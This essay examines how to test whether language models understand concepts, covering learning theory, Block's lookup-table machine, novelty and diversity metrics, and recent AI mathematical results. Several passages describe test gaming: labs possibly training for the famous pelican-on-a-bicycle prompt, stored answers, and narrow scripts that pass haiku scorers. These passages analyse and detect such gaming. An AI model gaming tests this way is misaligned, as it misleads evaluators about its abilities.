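*On Language Generation in the Limit with Bounded Memory* (Kleinberg, Saberi and colleagues, May 2026) proves that a learner can generate on every countable list even if it sees only the current example and remembers nothing else. The result requires that the adversary repeat each member only a finite number of times and that the learner output an infinite set instead of a single item.

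In the integer game, such a learner could respond to 7 with "all integers above 7". Every one of them is valid, and the adversary can't have shown them all. Always responding with a single integer, such as 8, would not be enough, because the adversary could show 8 first, so it would no longer be new.

Limiting memory reduces breadth much more. With no memory, a learner can't guarantee any positive density on every countable list. On a finite list of *k* sets, the best guarantee is 1 divided by the number of ways to choose ⌊(*k* − 1)/2⌋ items from *k* − 1. For 11 sets this is 1/252, which the learner reaches infinitely often, though not necessarily at every step. Remembering the most recent examples doesn't improve the guarantee, however many the learner keeps, because the adversary can fill the learner's memory with uninformative ones. But if the learner can store three examples of its choice,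 the guarantee for 11 sets rises to 1/35.

A learner that remembers only its last guess can also fail to name the target from a list of just three sets, although with unlimited memory it could name the target from any finite list.

### What this means for real models

The theorem shows that a learner can produce valid examples without being able to name the concept, but not that any actual model lacks a concept. A learner in the integer game could give valid examples and correctly name every target except the set of all integers. Its examples alone would not distinguish it from the learner that only adds one to the largest number.

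The game also differs from most example-generation tests. Its learner has the full list of candidates and can check any item against any of them, so the only thing it doesn't know is which one is the target. A model asked to write a haiku is told the concept's name but may not know the right rule. The game is closer to tests that demonstrate a concept without naming it, such as the coloured-grid puzzles.

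Real training also gives models information that the learner in the game never gets, including definitions, corrections, discussions of mistakes, and large differences in how often patterns appear. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) explains that the game deliberately leaves out statistical assumptions and the details of how a system works. Finding out whether a particular model learned a concept from its training therefore requires experiments.

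The results on naming apply more directly to the tester. Someone who sees only a model's examples must work out which rule the model follows, just as the learner does in the naming task. If the model could be following any of infinitely many rules, even an endless supply of examples may not identify the right one. Teachers have an easier task if, as Mancoridis and colleagues suggest, people misunderstand a concept in only a small number of ways, because naming is always possible on a finite list. A tester can also ask the model to judge items, including ones it would never produce. The items it rejects then serve as negative examples of its rule, provided it judges and generates by the same rule.

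## Could stored answers or a narrow program pass the test?

A list of stored answers can pass an example-generation test if there are few possible requests. Adding conditions to the requests can make the list impractically long, but a short program written for that one task may still pass. Philosophers have argued about an extreme version of this problem, a machine that holds a whole conversation by looking up its replies. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy sketched such a machine in 1956, and Ned Block gave the best-known account of it in 1981.

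### A machine that looks up its replies

In the Turing test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. But judges can be gullible, or prejudiced against machines. Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, therefore drops the judge and examines the claim that intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. Intelligence here means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than other people.

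Block's machine is a counterexample to this claim. A person can type only a finite number of different messages in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite. For each remark that could open the conversation, a team of programmers writes one sensible reply. They then write a reply to everything that could come next, and so on until the replies cover the full hour of conversation. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's fictional Aunt Bertha would say. During the test, the machine looks up the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

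The argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. If intelligence is the capacity to respond sensibly to any remarks, then anything with that capacity is intelligent.
2. A machine with a stored reply for every possible hour-long conversation is logically possible.
3. That machine has the capacity to respond sensibly.
4. The machine is not intelligent.
5. Therefore, the capacity to respond sensibly is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

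One objection to the third premise is that the machine fails after an hour. Block replies that people have a limit too, since nobody could keep up a conversation for 500 years.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Block says the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", because if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. In a similar example, Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The games are brilliant but aren't evidence of Jones's own ability. Block accepts that a machine could be intelligent without working as people do, just as Martians with quite different mental processes could be, but denies that a system that only searches a table could be.

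McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, argues that a table-lookup program could have intelligence of its own, not just that of people who wrote its replies. If researchers had a program that modelled a human mind, another program could convert it into a table of everything it would say, without anyone composing the replies. McDermott argues that if the original program had thoughts, the converted one should count as having them too.

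This weakens the comparison with Jones, but Block also argues in a footnote that the machine would be just as unintelligent if its table had come into existence by accident, because it does too little processing. The disagreement is then about whether converting a program into a table preserves its intelligence. A printed multiplication table gives the same answers as a calculator, but looking up an answer in it involves no multiplication.

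### Would the table fit in the universe?

Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues on combined statistical and physical grounds that a real test can rule it out.

Good performance on a large random sample of conversations is strong evidence that a system could also handle a large share of the conversations that never took place. Suppose a system can handle at most half of all possible conversations, and the tester picks *k* of them independently and at random. The chance that the system does well in more than three-quarters of those *k* conversations is less than *e*^(−*k*/16), which is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10^27 for 1,000.

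The physical step is to estimate how much storage a table would need to cover that share. English carries roughly one bit per character, so each additional character about doubles the number of possible conversations. Shieber generously assumes that the universe could store one bit in every Planck volume, a region about 10^−35 metres across, and rounds the total up to 10^200 bits. A table of that size could cover conversations of up to about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say. Even if the universe could hold 10^1200 bits, the limit would be about 800 words.

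*There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines* (Shieber, 2014) estimates that a table of stored replies the size of the universe could sustain a Turing test for at most about 37 seconds. Because signals can't travel faster than light, the machine could not fetch replies from distant parts of the table in time, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds. A table with a radius of one mile and a more realistic storage density would last less than six seconds.

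So a real system that passes a long and varied Turing test must produce its replies from something much smaller than a list, such as general rules or patterns, and in that sense it must have compressed the list.

Block had already considered the table's size in his 1981 paper. He put the number of possible conversations at around 10^1500, more than the number of particles in the universe, but answered that a claim about what intelligence *is* fails if a counterexample is even logically possible. Posting on an internet forum as NedBlock (2010), he agreed that the machine is impossible but said this doesn't matter because the point is conceptual.

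Block would probably also say that Shieber concedes the main point in his reply. Anyone who says that a system is intelligent if it responds sensibly *and* doesn't rely on an enormous table has added a condition about how the system works inside. Shieber answers that behaviour can be evidence that the system meets this condition.

Block and Shieber can both be right, because Block's argument is about what intelligence is and Shieber's is about what a test result is evidence for. People who test real systems need Shieber's kind of argument. However, Shieber doesn't show that every compact system that passes is intelligent, and he says that some other argument against the Turing test might succeed. Block suggested that a computer simulating a person's neurons might behave intelligently without being intelligent, but he later told Shieber that this went too far.

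Block also describes replacing the full table with a much smaller one and some tricks. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", it might reply, "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. The program rarely fooled people for long once they explored what it could do, but many example-generation tests are narrower than a conversation.

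### How many haiku would a list need?

Suppose a tester asks for a haiku that is about one of 10,000 topics, contains one of 10,000 words, and avoids one of the 26 letters. This request has 10,000 × 10,000 × 26 = 2.6 billion versions. Most are possible, but some are not, such as a haiku that contains "river" and avoids the letter *r*.

Storing 2.6 billion haiku would be easy. At about 70 characters each, they would take less than 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Writing them would be harder, since a poet who wrote one a minute, day and night, would need almost 5,000 years.

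But one haiku can answer many requests. The earlier one on friendship, "Cold rain on the roof, / a friend pours tea and we wait / for the bus to come," contains 16 different words and avoids eight letters (*g*, *j*, *k*, *q*, *v*, *x*, *y* and *z*). If all 16 words are on the tester's list, the poem answers 16 × 8 = 128 versions of the request. If no two poems answered the same version, about 20 million such haiku would be enough. The true number would be higher, because common words like "the" would appear in many of them, but a developer could have a language model write them all. Preparing a list of answers to a prompt is therefore easier than it would be if each version needed its own answer.

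Adding conditions quickly increases the number of possible versions. Requiring two words instead of one raises it to about 13 trillion. The tester needs to try only a few, as long as the choice is random and the developer can't predict it. If a list of stored answers covers 1% of the versions, the chance that it covers all of ten random requests is 1 in 10^20.

Constraints do much less to stop a short program written for this one task. The program could use a pronouncing dictionary and, for each topic, a set of words that often appear near it in ordinary text. It would discard every word with the forbidden letter, put the required word in one line and fill the remaining syllables with words related to the topic. It could answer nearly every version of the task, including ones its programmer never thought of. Most of the poems would be bad, but a scorer that checked only the syllables, the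 required word and the forbidden letter would pass them.

Shieber's argument doesn't rule out a narrow program, because such a program is already compact. The argument works for the Turing test because the judge can ask about anything. Passing a test that asks only for haiku, however many conditions it adds, shows at most that the system has a compact method for writing haiku.

A program that can check examples can often produce them too, by guessing until one passes. For instance, half of all random two-by-two games give Player 1 a strictly dominant strategy, so a program that fills in payoffs at random and checks them needs two attempts on average. This method fails when valid examples are too rare to find by guessing, as with sonnets made from random words. It also fails when no program can check the examples, but then the tester needs people or another model to judge them.

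### New definitions and removed topics

A narrow program can even produce new concepts. The discussion under *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, a 2023 forum post by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, covers what a language model would have to do to show that general AI was close. One suggestion was to solve a mathematical problem by introducing a new and useful definition.

A participant, probably Benson-Tilsen, replied that a simple script could print a large number of definitions by pairing up properties from a list. Each definition would describe a topological space (a set with a very general notion of nearness) in which every subset with the first property also has the second. With a list of 200 properties, the script would print 39,800 definitions. Some might be new and some might be useful. For example, mathematicians study spaces in which every compact subset is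 closed, which is a definition of this form.

The script can't identify which of its definitions are worth studying, so a mathematician who picks out a good one has done the difficult part. A tester who counted only the best of thousands of outputs would credit the script with the mathematician's judgement. A fairer test would ask the system for one definition and a problem it helps to solve. The participant said it would be much more impressive if a model had been the first to find one of the standard notions of curvature.

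The same participant proposed testing whether a model can learn a concept that is missing from its training data. Researchers would remove everything about angular momentum, a measure of rotational motion, but keep the material on ordinary momentum and rotation. They would train a model on the rest, show it some examples, give it time to think, and then ask it questions about angular momentum. The participant contrasted this with learning a category such as "red and smaller than a microwave", which only combines familiar ideas.

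The proposal has an advantage over adding constraints to a prompt. If the removal is complete, the model can't have stored the answers or learned a special method for the topic, so success would be evidence that it can learn a concept from a few examples. That ability is closer to what people mean by general intelligence than producing examples of a concept the model has seen thousands of times.

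However, it isn't clear what researchers should remove. Angular momentum explains why skaters spin faster when they pull in their arms, and why planets move faster when they are closer to the sun. If those facts stay in the data, the model may infer the concept from them. If researchers remove too much, the model may fail because it lacks the physics it needs, not because it can't learn.

Another participant expected that a strong reasoning model could find the concept from a set of suitable problems by identifying a quantity useful in all of them, the cross product of position and momentum. (A cross product is a way of multiplying two quantities that have directions.) The proposer then called the original example underspecified and asked whether the cross product should have been removed too. Physicists had worked out angular momentum in detail before mathematicians explicitly developed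 the cross product, so a model that has the cross product starts with an advantage those physicists lacked.

The test would also be expensive, as the proposer acknowledged. Researchers would have to train a new model from scratch for each topic they removed. If the model failed, they would also need a model of the same size trained with the topic included, to check that the questions weren't too hard for a model of that size. Using smaller models would be cheaper, but a small model's failure is weak evidence about a large one. Claims about general ability would also require success on many more topics than angular momentum.

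A third participant doubted that new concepts are so important, and argued that intelligence is mostly about combining existing ones efficiently. On that view, the script's flaw is that it has no way to search for good combinations. The removed-topic test would still be informative, but a test of whether a model can find useful combinations of familiar concepts would be cheaper and perhaps equally relevant.

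### Prompts that everyone knows

Most testers can't retrain a model, so they look for requests that its developers are unlikely to have prepared for. In *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early version of GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams with code. This version worked only with text, but its code produced a recognisable unicorn. They repeated the request over about a month while OpenAI was still developing the model, and the drawings improved. They also removed the horn from the code and asked the model to put it back, which required identifying the shapes that formed the head.

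The drawing was interesting mainly because nobody was likely to have trained the model to draw unicorns in TikZ. *The flawed Turing test* makes a similar point about an imaginary AI built to track rats across a city. If that AI unexpectedly passed a Turing test that nobody had heard of, that would be strong evidence of intelligence. But the Turing test is famous, so the first machines to pass it are likely to have been designed to do so. By the same reasoning, the unicorn drawing became weaker evidence once its publication had made it well known.

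The best-known prompt of this kind is now "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". SVG is a text format that describes a picture as shapes and coordinates. In *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, the software developer Simon Willison explains that the test was a response to the release of about 30 significant models in six months and to increasingly unsatisfying benchmark scores and leaderboards.

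People often ask whether AI companies train their models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. Willison (2025), in *What happens if AI labs train for pelicans riding bicycles?*, answered that they would get caught. If a model suddenly drew an excellent pelican on a bicycle, Willison would ask it for other creatures on other vehicles, and much worse results would reveal the training. Willison added that even the best models still drew the pelican badly, and that an OpenAI employee had denied training for SVG art.

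Willison had made only occasional spot checks of this kind. In *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*, Castillo (2026) ran a systematic test for about $80. Seven models drew each of eight animals on each of six vehicles three times, making 1,008 pictures in total. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, rated the animal, the vehicle and how well they fitted together, each from 1 to 5.

The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd out of the 48 combinations. That alone doesn't rule out special training, because pelicans and bicycles may be hard to draw. Castillo therefore estimated how far each model's score on the famous combination exceeded the score predicted from its other drawings and the combination's difficulty. GLM-5.2 had the largest advantage, 0.35 points, which could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12). All 21 pelicans on bicycles faced right, but this isn't strong evidence of a memorised picture, because pelicans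 and bicycles usually faced right in the other combinations too.

The study is evidence against crude cheating, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Its estimates were uncertain by about 0.6 points in either direction, and Castillo didn't check the judge's ratings for consistency. It also compared each company with the average of all seven, so if they had all trained on the pelican to the same extent, the pelican would just have seemed easy to draw. Training on pelicans might also improve a model's drawings of herons, which would hide the difference that Willison's test is meant to detect.

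Castillo points out that the experiment can't detect a company that trains its models to draw SVG pictures in general, as Google does openly, because those models would improve on every combination. This training isn't cheating if the claim is only that the model can draw SVG pictures, because the model has learned to do so. But it makes the drawing weaker evidence of general intelligence. Varied prompts can expose a memorised pelican, but they can't show whether a model draws well because of broad ability or extensive practice. The same problem affects other tests, including the ARC-AGI puzzles, where developers can train models on similar puzzles.

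People who see only published results also may not know how the questions were chosen. Shieber compares them to the audience at a "cooked demo", where the presenter asks only questions that the program is known to handle. A single impressive pelican or haiku on a web page is weak evidence unless readers know how the tester chose the prompt and how many attempts the model made. Testers can reduce this problem by announcing in advance how they will draw prompts at random and then publishing every result.

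## How new and how varied are the examples that models produce?

Language models usually produce examples with new wording, but they often repeat the same few ideas. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models the same open-ended questions ten times each. GPT-4o gave about three different answers per question, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave fewer than two. But models from 2026 have produced examples that nobody had come up with before, including one that settled a decades-old math problem.

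### Valid, new and varied

A set of examples can be valid, new relative to the model's training data, and varied, but having two of these properties doesn't guarantee the third. A model asked for ten metaphors about time could produce ones that are valid and new but all alike, valid and varied but copied from its training data, or new and varied but not metaphors about time.

The first model lists ten metaphors for time: money, a river, a thief, a healer, a teacher, an arrow, a wheel, a gift, a judge and a circle. The second also lists ten, but each is a customs officer who confiscated something of my uncle's, and only the item changes, from his kettle to his banjo and so on. The third writes ten unrelated sentences, such as "Nine canaries audited the harbour", none of which compares time with anything. The results below assume that nobody has published the second model's metaphors or the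 third model's sentences before.

| Output | Valid | New | Different ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten stock sayings | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Ten customs officers | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten unrelated sentences | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The first model may have recalled all its answers. The second has clearly made a metaphor, but the tester can't tell whether it could make another kind. Testers therefore need new examples to rule out recall, and varied examples to find out how much of the concept a model can handle.

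### Newness as a lack of shared wording

Researchers usually measure newness by looking for n-grams (strings of *n* consecutive words) that the output shares with a large body of text. McCoy and colleagues used such comparisons in their RAVEN study (2023) to investigate how much language models copy from their training data.

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduces a score called the Creativity Index. For a given minimum length *L*, the method finds every string of at least *L* words that a text shares with a collection of 900 million web documents. The text's *L*-uniqueness is the share of its words that lie outside all of those strings. The index is the sum of the text's *L*-uniqueness over a range of values of *L*.

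The sentence "Time is a river that stole my uncle's banjo yesterday" has ten words. If the collection contains "time is a river that" but no other string of five or more words from the sentence, five of the ten words belong to the shared string, so the sentence's uniqueness is 50% for *L* = 5 and 100% for *L* = 6. If a model changes the opening to "Time's a stream that", the idea stays the same, but the uniqueness for *L* = 5 rises to 100% as long as the collection doesn't contain the new wording.

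To catch such rewording, Lu and colleagues also counted close paraphrases, which they identified by measuring how much the words of two passages differ in meaning. For fiction, published authors scored 52.2% higher than the models when only exact matches counted, and 102.5% higher when paraphrases counted too. Some of the models' apparently new wording was therefore close to existing text.

When only exact matches were counted, people also scored 31.1% higher in poetry and 115.3% higher in speeches. However, the human texts included famous speeches and popular poems, so the gap between models and ordinary writers may be smaller. The models, such as ChatGPT and LLaMA 2 Chat, are also several generations old. Further training on human preferences, which makes a model more helpful and safer, lowered the models' scores by an average of 30.1%.

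### Does unusual wording mean originality?

In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether unusual wording is a good sign of creativity. They recruited 26 professional writers to read 50 passages of fiction from the *New Yorker* and 50 by two OLMo models, whose training data is public. The writers judged selected phrases, which counted as creative if they made sense on their own, fitted the context and seemed original.

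An increase of one standard deviation in the rarity of a phrase's wording roughly doubled the odds that it counted as creative. But even in the quarter of phrases with the rarest wording, about 91% of the judgements were that the phrase was not creative. This is partly because the writers rated phrases as original only 7% of the time, so most phrases in any large group would be judged not creative.

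The measure also missed phrases that used ordinary words in a surprising way. About a quarter of the creative phrases had wording that was more common than average. One was "Even when you're here, you're not here", which a writer praised for showing a narrator's emotional distance.

In the OLMo models' passages, phrases with rarer wording were less likely to fit the context, which wasn't true of the human passages. A smaller follow-up included GPT-5, which wrote of blessings said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". A professional writer judged that this very rare wording didn't fit. GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 had about half the human authors' odds of producing a creative phrase. Each model wrote only five passages, though, and most people would also struggle to match authors published in the *New Yorker*.

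Overlap measures are better at detecting copying than at proving originality. If a model's haiku shares two whole lines with a published one, the model probably recalled them. A haiku that shares no lines may express a new idea, reword an old one or be nonsense.

### How often does one model repeat itself?

Zhang and colleagues counted two answers as different if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different names therefore count as the same answer. The researchers labelled 1,000 pairs of answers and trained a small model to label the rest. On 100 further pairs, the model's labels matched human labels 79% of the time according to the main text, but 71% according to the appendix, so the counts of different answers are approximate.

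They used 1,100 requests, such as "Tell me a riddle" and "List a capital city in Africa". They also combined variety and quality in one score:

*score = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × u_i*

Here *k* is the number of answers, *u_i* is the quality of answer *i* on a scale from 1 to 10, and *p*, set at 0.8, is the chance that the user asks for another answer. The sum includes only answers that differ from all earlier ones. A model that gave the same answer of quality 8 ten times would score 1.8, while one that gave ten different answers of that quality would score 8.

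The table shows six of the 20 models. The numbers in the Llama and Gemma names are the models' sizes in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Different answers out of ten | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

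Within a family, larger models tended to give less varied answers. Llama 3.2 1B gave the most varied answers of all, but its low combined score means many of them were poor.

Eight of the researchers also answered 100 of the requests, and their answers varied more than those of most models. When asked for the best car to get in 2023, they named eight different cars. GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five of its published answers.

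The comparison isn't entirely fair. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that one person asked eight times would probably keep naming the same car. The researchers also knew what the study was about and may have avoided obvious answers. Rolling an imaginary 20-sided die is a clearer case, because one person should give varied answers. GPT-4o's five published rolls were 14, 17, 15, 17 and 13.

Models gave much more varied answers when the researchers kept earlier answers in the conversation and asked for a different one each time. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro then roughly matched the variety of the eight people. Rewording the request, or telling the model to give each user a novel answer, increased variety only slightly.

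A tester who sends the same request ten times learns which examples a model tends to offer. A model that always starts with a haiku about rain may still be able to write about many other things, so asking for ten different examples in one conversation and counting the valid ones is a better way to measure how much of a concept it can cover.

### Do different models have the same ideas?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Hivemind* that asking several models instead of one often doesn't produce more varied answers. They put 100 open-ended requests to more than 70 models, 50 times each, and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. They compared the answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Unrelated texts had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, and identical texts have a similarity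 of 1.

For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the model's answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were almost as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair of models. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, both used the phrase "with bold, eye-catching" when describing iPhone cases. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, the metaphors appeared to form two groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

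*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the metaphor test on 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5 recorded what each of the 750 answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. These shares add up to more than 100% because some answers offered several metaphors. In answers from 43 of the original models, a river appeared in 90.2% and weaving in only 3.3%. The models therefore had one main metaphor and many much rarer ones, rather than two main metaphors.

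That is still very little variety. A count of different ideas can hide this, because it gives a metaphor that appears once the same weight as one that appears 600 times. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore calculated an effective number of ideas:

*effective number = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)*

Here *p_i* is the share of examples that use idea *i*. Three equally common ideas have an effective number of 3. If eight of ten metaphors use a river, one a thief and one a weaver, the effective number is only 1.9. The effective number was 1.86 for the 617 answers from the newer models that gave a single metaphor.

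Schaeffer and colleagues' more serious objection is that unrelated texts are the wrong baseline. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will be far more similar than unrelated texts even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the similarity between answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median similarity was about 0.7, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61.2% of all pairs exceeded 0.8, roughly two to three times that share. The models do repeat ideas, but less than the comparison with unrelated texts suggests.

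Neither study shows whether people would have produced more varied examples. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the models may reflect how people write. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting metaphors from paid participants online, but suspected that language models had written most of them, so they did not use the metaphors as a human baseline.

### Can settings and instructions add variety?

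Developers can raise a model's temperature to make less likely words more common, but too high a temperature tends to produce incoherent text. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely words according to the probability of the most likely word. It reduced the most extreme repetition, but 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that this is weak evidence against changing the settings, because raters in earlier studies didn't find min-p's output more varied than that of ordinary sampling. They also tested five rewordings of the request for a metaphor. The most effective told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery who avoids clichés. Across all 15 models, this raised the effective rank of the answers' embeddings, a measure of how many dimensions they vary in, from 43.7 to 120.2.

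When a model labelled the core idea of each answer, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could be chance. Under the best rewordings, the most common idea's share of the answers that the labelling model could classify fell from 48% to about 34%. But the model also failed to classify about twice as many answers as before, which makes these results harder to interpret.

Embeddings can therefore have the same weakness as word overlap, because a model can appear more varied by expressing an old idea in different words. A tester who wants to know whether a model has a broad grasp of metaphor should also count the distinct ideas.

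### Drawings made from one example

Variety is also easy to achieve if validity doesn't matter, so a tester needs to measure both. *Diversity vs. Recognizability* (Boutin, Singhal and colleagues, 2022) plotted one against the other for drawings. It used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters made for an earlier challenge in learning from single examples. A model received one example of a character absent from its training data and drew new versions of it.

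**Recognisability** is the share of drawings that a second program identifies correctly. This program gets one example of each of 20 characters and classifies each drawing as one of them.

**Diversity** is how much the drawings of one character differ from each other. A third program turns each drawing *v_i* into a list of numbers *f(v_i)*, so that drawings that look alike get similar lists. For *N* drawings, the diversity is the standard deviation of these lists:

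*diversity = √( Σ (f(v_i) − mean)² / (N − 1) )*

A model that copies the example exactly has high recognisability and zero diversity. A model that scribbles at random has high diversity, but the second program can't recognise what the model draws. The best drawings would be recognisable and cover the full range of ways to write the character.

The models trained to produce fakes that a second network could not detect drew recognisable characters with little variety. Those that learned to compress and rebuild pictures drew more varied characters that were harder to recognise. The number of versions of a character that a model was shown together during training had an especially large effect. Raising it from 2 to 20 increased recognisability from 53% to 96% but halved diversity. This trade-off resembles the conflict between validity and breadth in the mathematical game of generation.

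The best model came close to people on both axes. But the people who drew the Omniglot characters were told to copy them as accurately as possible, so their drawings varied less than they could have.

In *Diffusion Models as Artists*, Boutin, Fel and colleagues (2023) used drawings from *Quick, Draw!*, a game that gives people less than 20 seconds to draw a named object. They also tested diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step. On average, these models' drawings came close to people's in recognisability and diversity.

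The models could make typical drawings almost as well as people could, but their more original drawings were less likely than people's to be recognisable as the concept. The averages hid this difference, which appeared when the researchers compared drawings of equal originality, measured as distance from the example. At an originality of 0.75, the second program recognised 96% of people's drawings, about 92% of those by the best diffusion model and 87% of those by a simpler one. It recognised people's drawings more often than the models' at every level above 0.53.

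One reason, the researchers speculate, may be that people know which features matter. In a separate experiment, 102 people marked the parts of drawings they thought were most useful for identifying the object. For a cat's head they marked the ears, while a similar map for the best diffusion model highlighted the whole outline. Someone who relies on the ears can change everything else and still draw a recognisable cat.

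The comparison also favours people, because the players knew the name of the object and had seen many cats, while each model had only one picture to work from. The models were also tiny by current standards, with about 13 million parameters. The results therefore don't show whether today's image generators have the same weakness.

### An example nobody had before

Mathematics offers a stricter test of newness, because mathematicians may have spent decades searching for an example without finding one. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem.

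The problem concerns bounded linear operators, which are rules that move the points of a space while preserving addition and scaling. They never multiply a point's distance from the origin by more than a fixed factor. An invariant subspace is a smaller flat part of the space, such as a line or plane through the origin, that the operator maps into itself. For example, a rotation of ordinary space maps its axis into itself.

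Mathematicians wanted to know whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than the origin alone and the whole space. A Hilbert space is a space in which lengths and angles are defined. It is separable if some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point, and a subspace is closed if it includes all its limit points. Claude showed that the answer is no by constructing an operator that has no such subspace.

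The proof is only five pages long, as noted in the title of Antipov's (2026) news report, *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"). A formal version, which computers can check, passed three independent proof checkers, according to *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026). The audit also found that the statement this version proves is the original problem, not an easier one. As a control, the auditors removed the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the statement false, and the computer rejected the proof.

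The computer check establishes that the example is valid, and the history of the problem shows that it is new. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators of this kind on Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces where angles may not be defined, but the question for Hilbert spaces stayed open. Two preprints from 2023 argued that no such operator exists on a Hilbert space. If nobody had found an example, Claude can't have recalled one from its training data.

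The result can't be a reworded version of a known operator either, because that would not have solved an open problem. Claude may well have learned techniques from the earlier constructions, but human mathematicians do that too.

A single counterexample can't show how varied a model's examples are. It also can't show how often the model fails, and neither can a single published pelican. Anthropic's researchers credit the result to the model, but they also read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

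Claude has succeeded in more than one field of mathematics. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. As The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* explains, the conjecture is roughly that a map built from polynomials must have a polynomial inverse if its Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant. The counterexample is a map from three-dimensional space to itself that meets this condition but has no inverse. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* places the problem in algebraic geometry, whereas the invariant subspace problem belongs to operator theory.

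Both counterexamples had to meet exact conditions, so the models had a clear target and people could verify the results. A request for an original metaphor or a subtle case of a psychological bias has no such conditions. A model that can refute a conjecture may still give a familiar metaphor, such as comparing time to a river, when asked for an original one.

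## Does success carry over to other kinds of task on the same concept?

Success on one kind of task carries over only partly to other kinds on the same concept. In *PotARCin*, five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, solved between 63% and 89% of a set of coloured-grid puzzles. When they had to use the rule behind each puzzle in five other ways, they succeeded at all five for only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. However, a model that has the concept may still fail at a new kind of task, because each kind requires other abilities too.

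### Separating the concept from the format

A score from a single test paradigm (one way of posing and scoring a task) reflects both the ability being tested and skill at the format. To write a haiku about trains with no adjectives, a model has to know what a haiku is and follow several instructions at once. To judge whether a poem is a haiku, it also has to avoid saying yes too readily. If every question has the same format, the tester can't tell which of these skills explains why one model scores higher than another.

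Psychologists had the same problem with questionnaires and ratings. In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring at least two abilities, each by at least two methods, and putting all the correlations in one table. Two measures of the same ability by different methods should correlate more strongly than either does with a measure of another ability by the same method. This pattern would be evidence of both convergent and discriminant validity.

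Suppose four models are tested on two concepts, slant rhymes and dominant strategies. For each concept, they have to recognise examples and write their own. The scores below are invented.

| Model | Recognising rhymes | Recognising dominance | Writing rhymes | Writing games with dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 70 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| C | 60 | 70 | 40 | 50 |
| D | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |

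These scores produce the following correlations. Each row covers two pairs of tests, which happen to have the same correlation.

| What the two tests share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The concept but not the format | 0.17 |
| The format but not the concept | 0.67 |
| Neither | −0.17 |

With these numbers, a model's score for writing rhymes is a better guide to how well it writes games than to how well it recognises rhymes. Model D is among the best at writing rhymes and among the worst at recognising them. A tester with only the writing scores might think they ranked the models by "understanding of rhyme" when they mostly reflected skill at writing on request.

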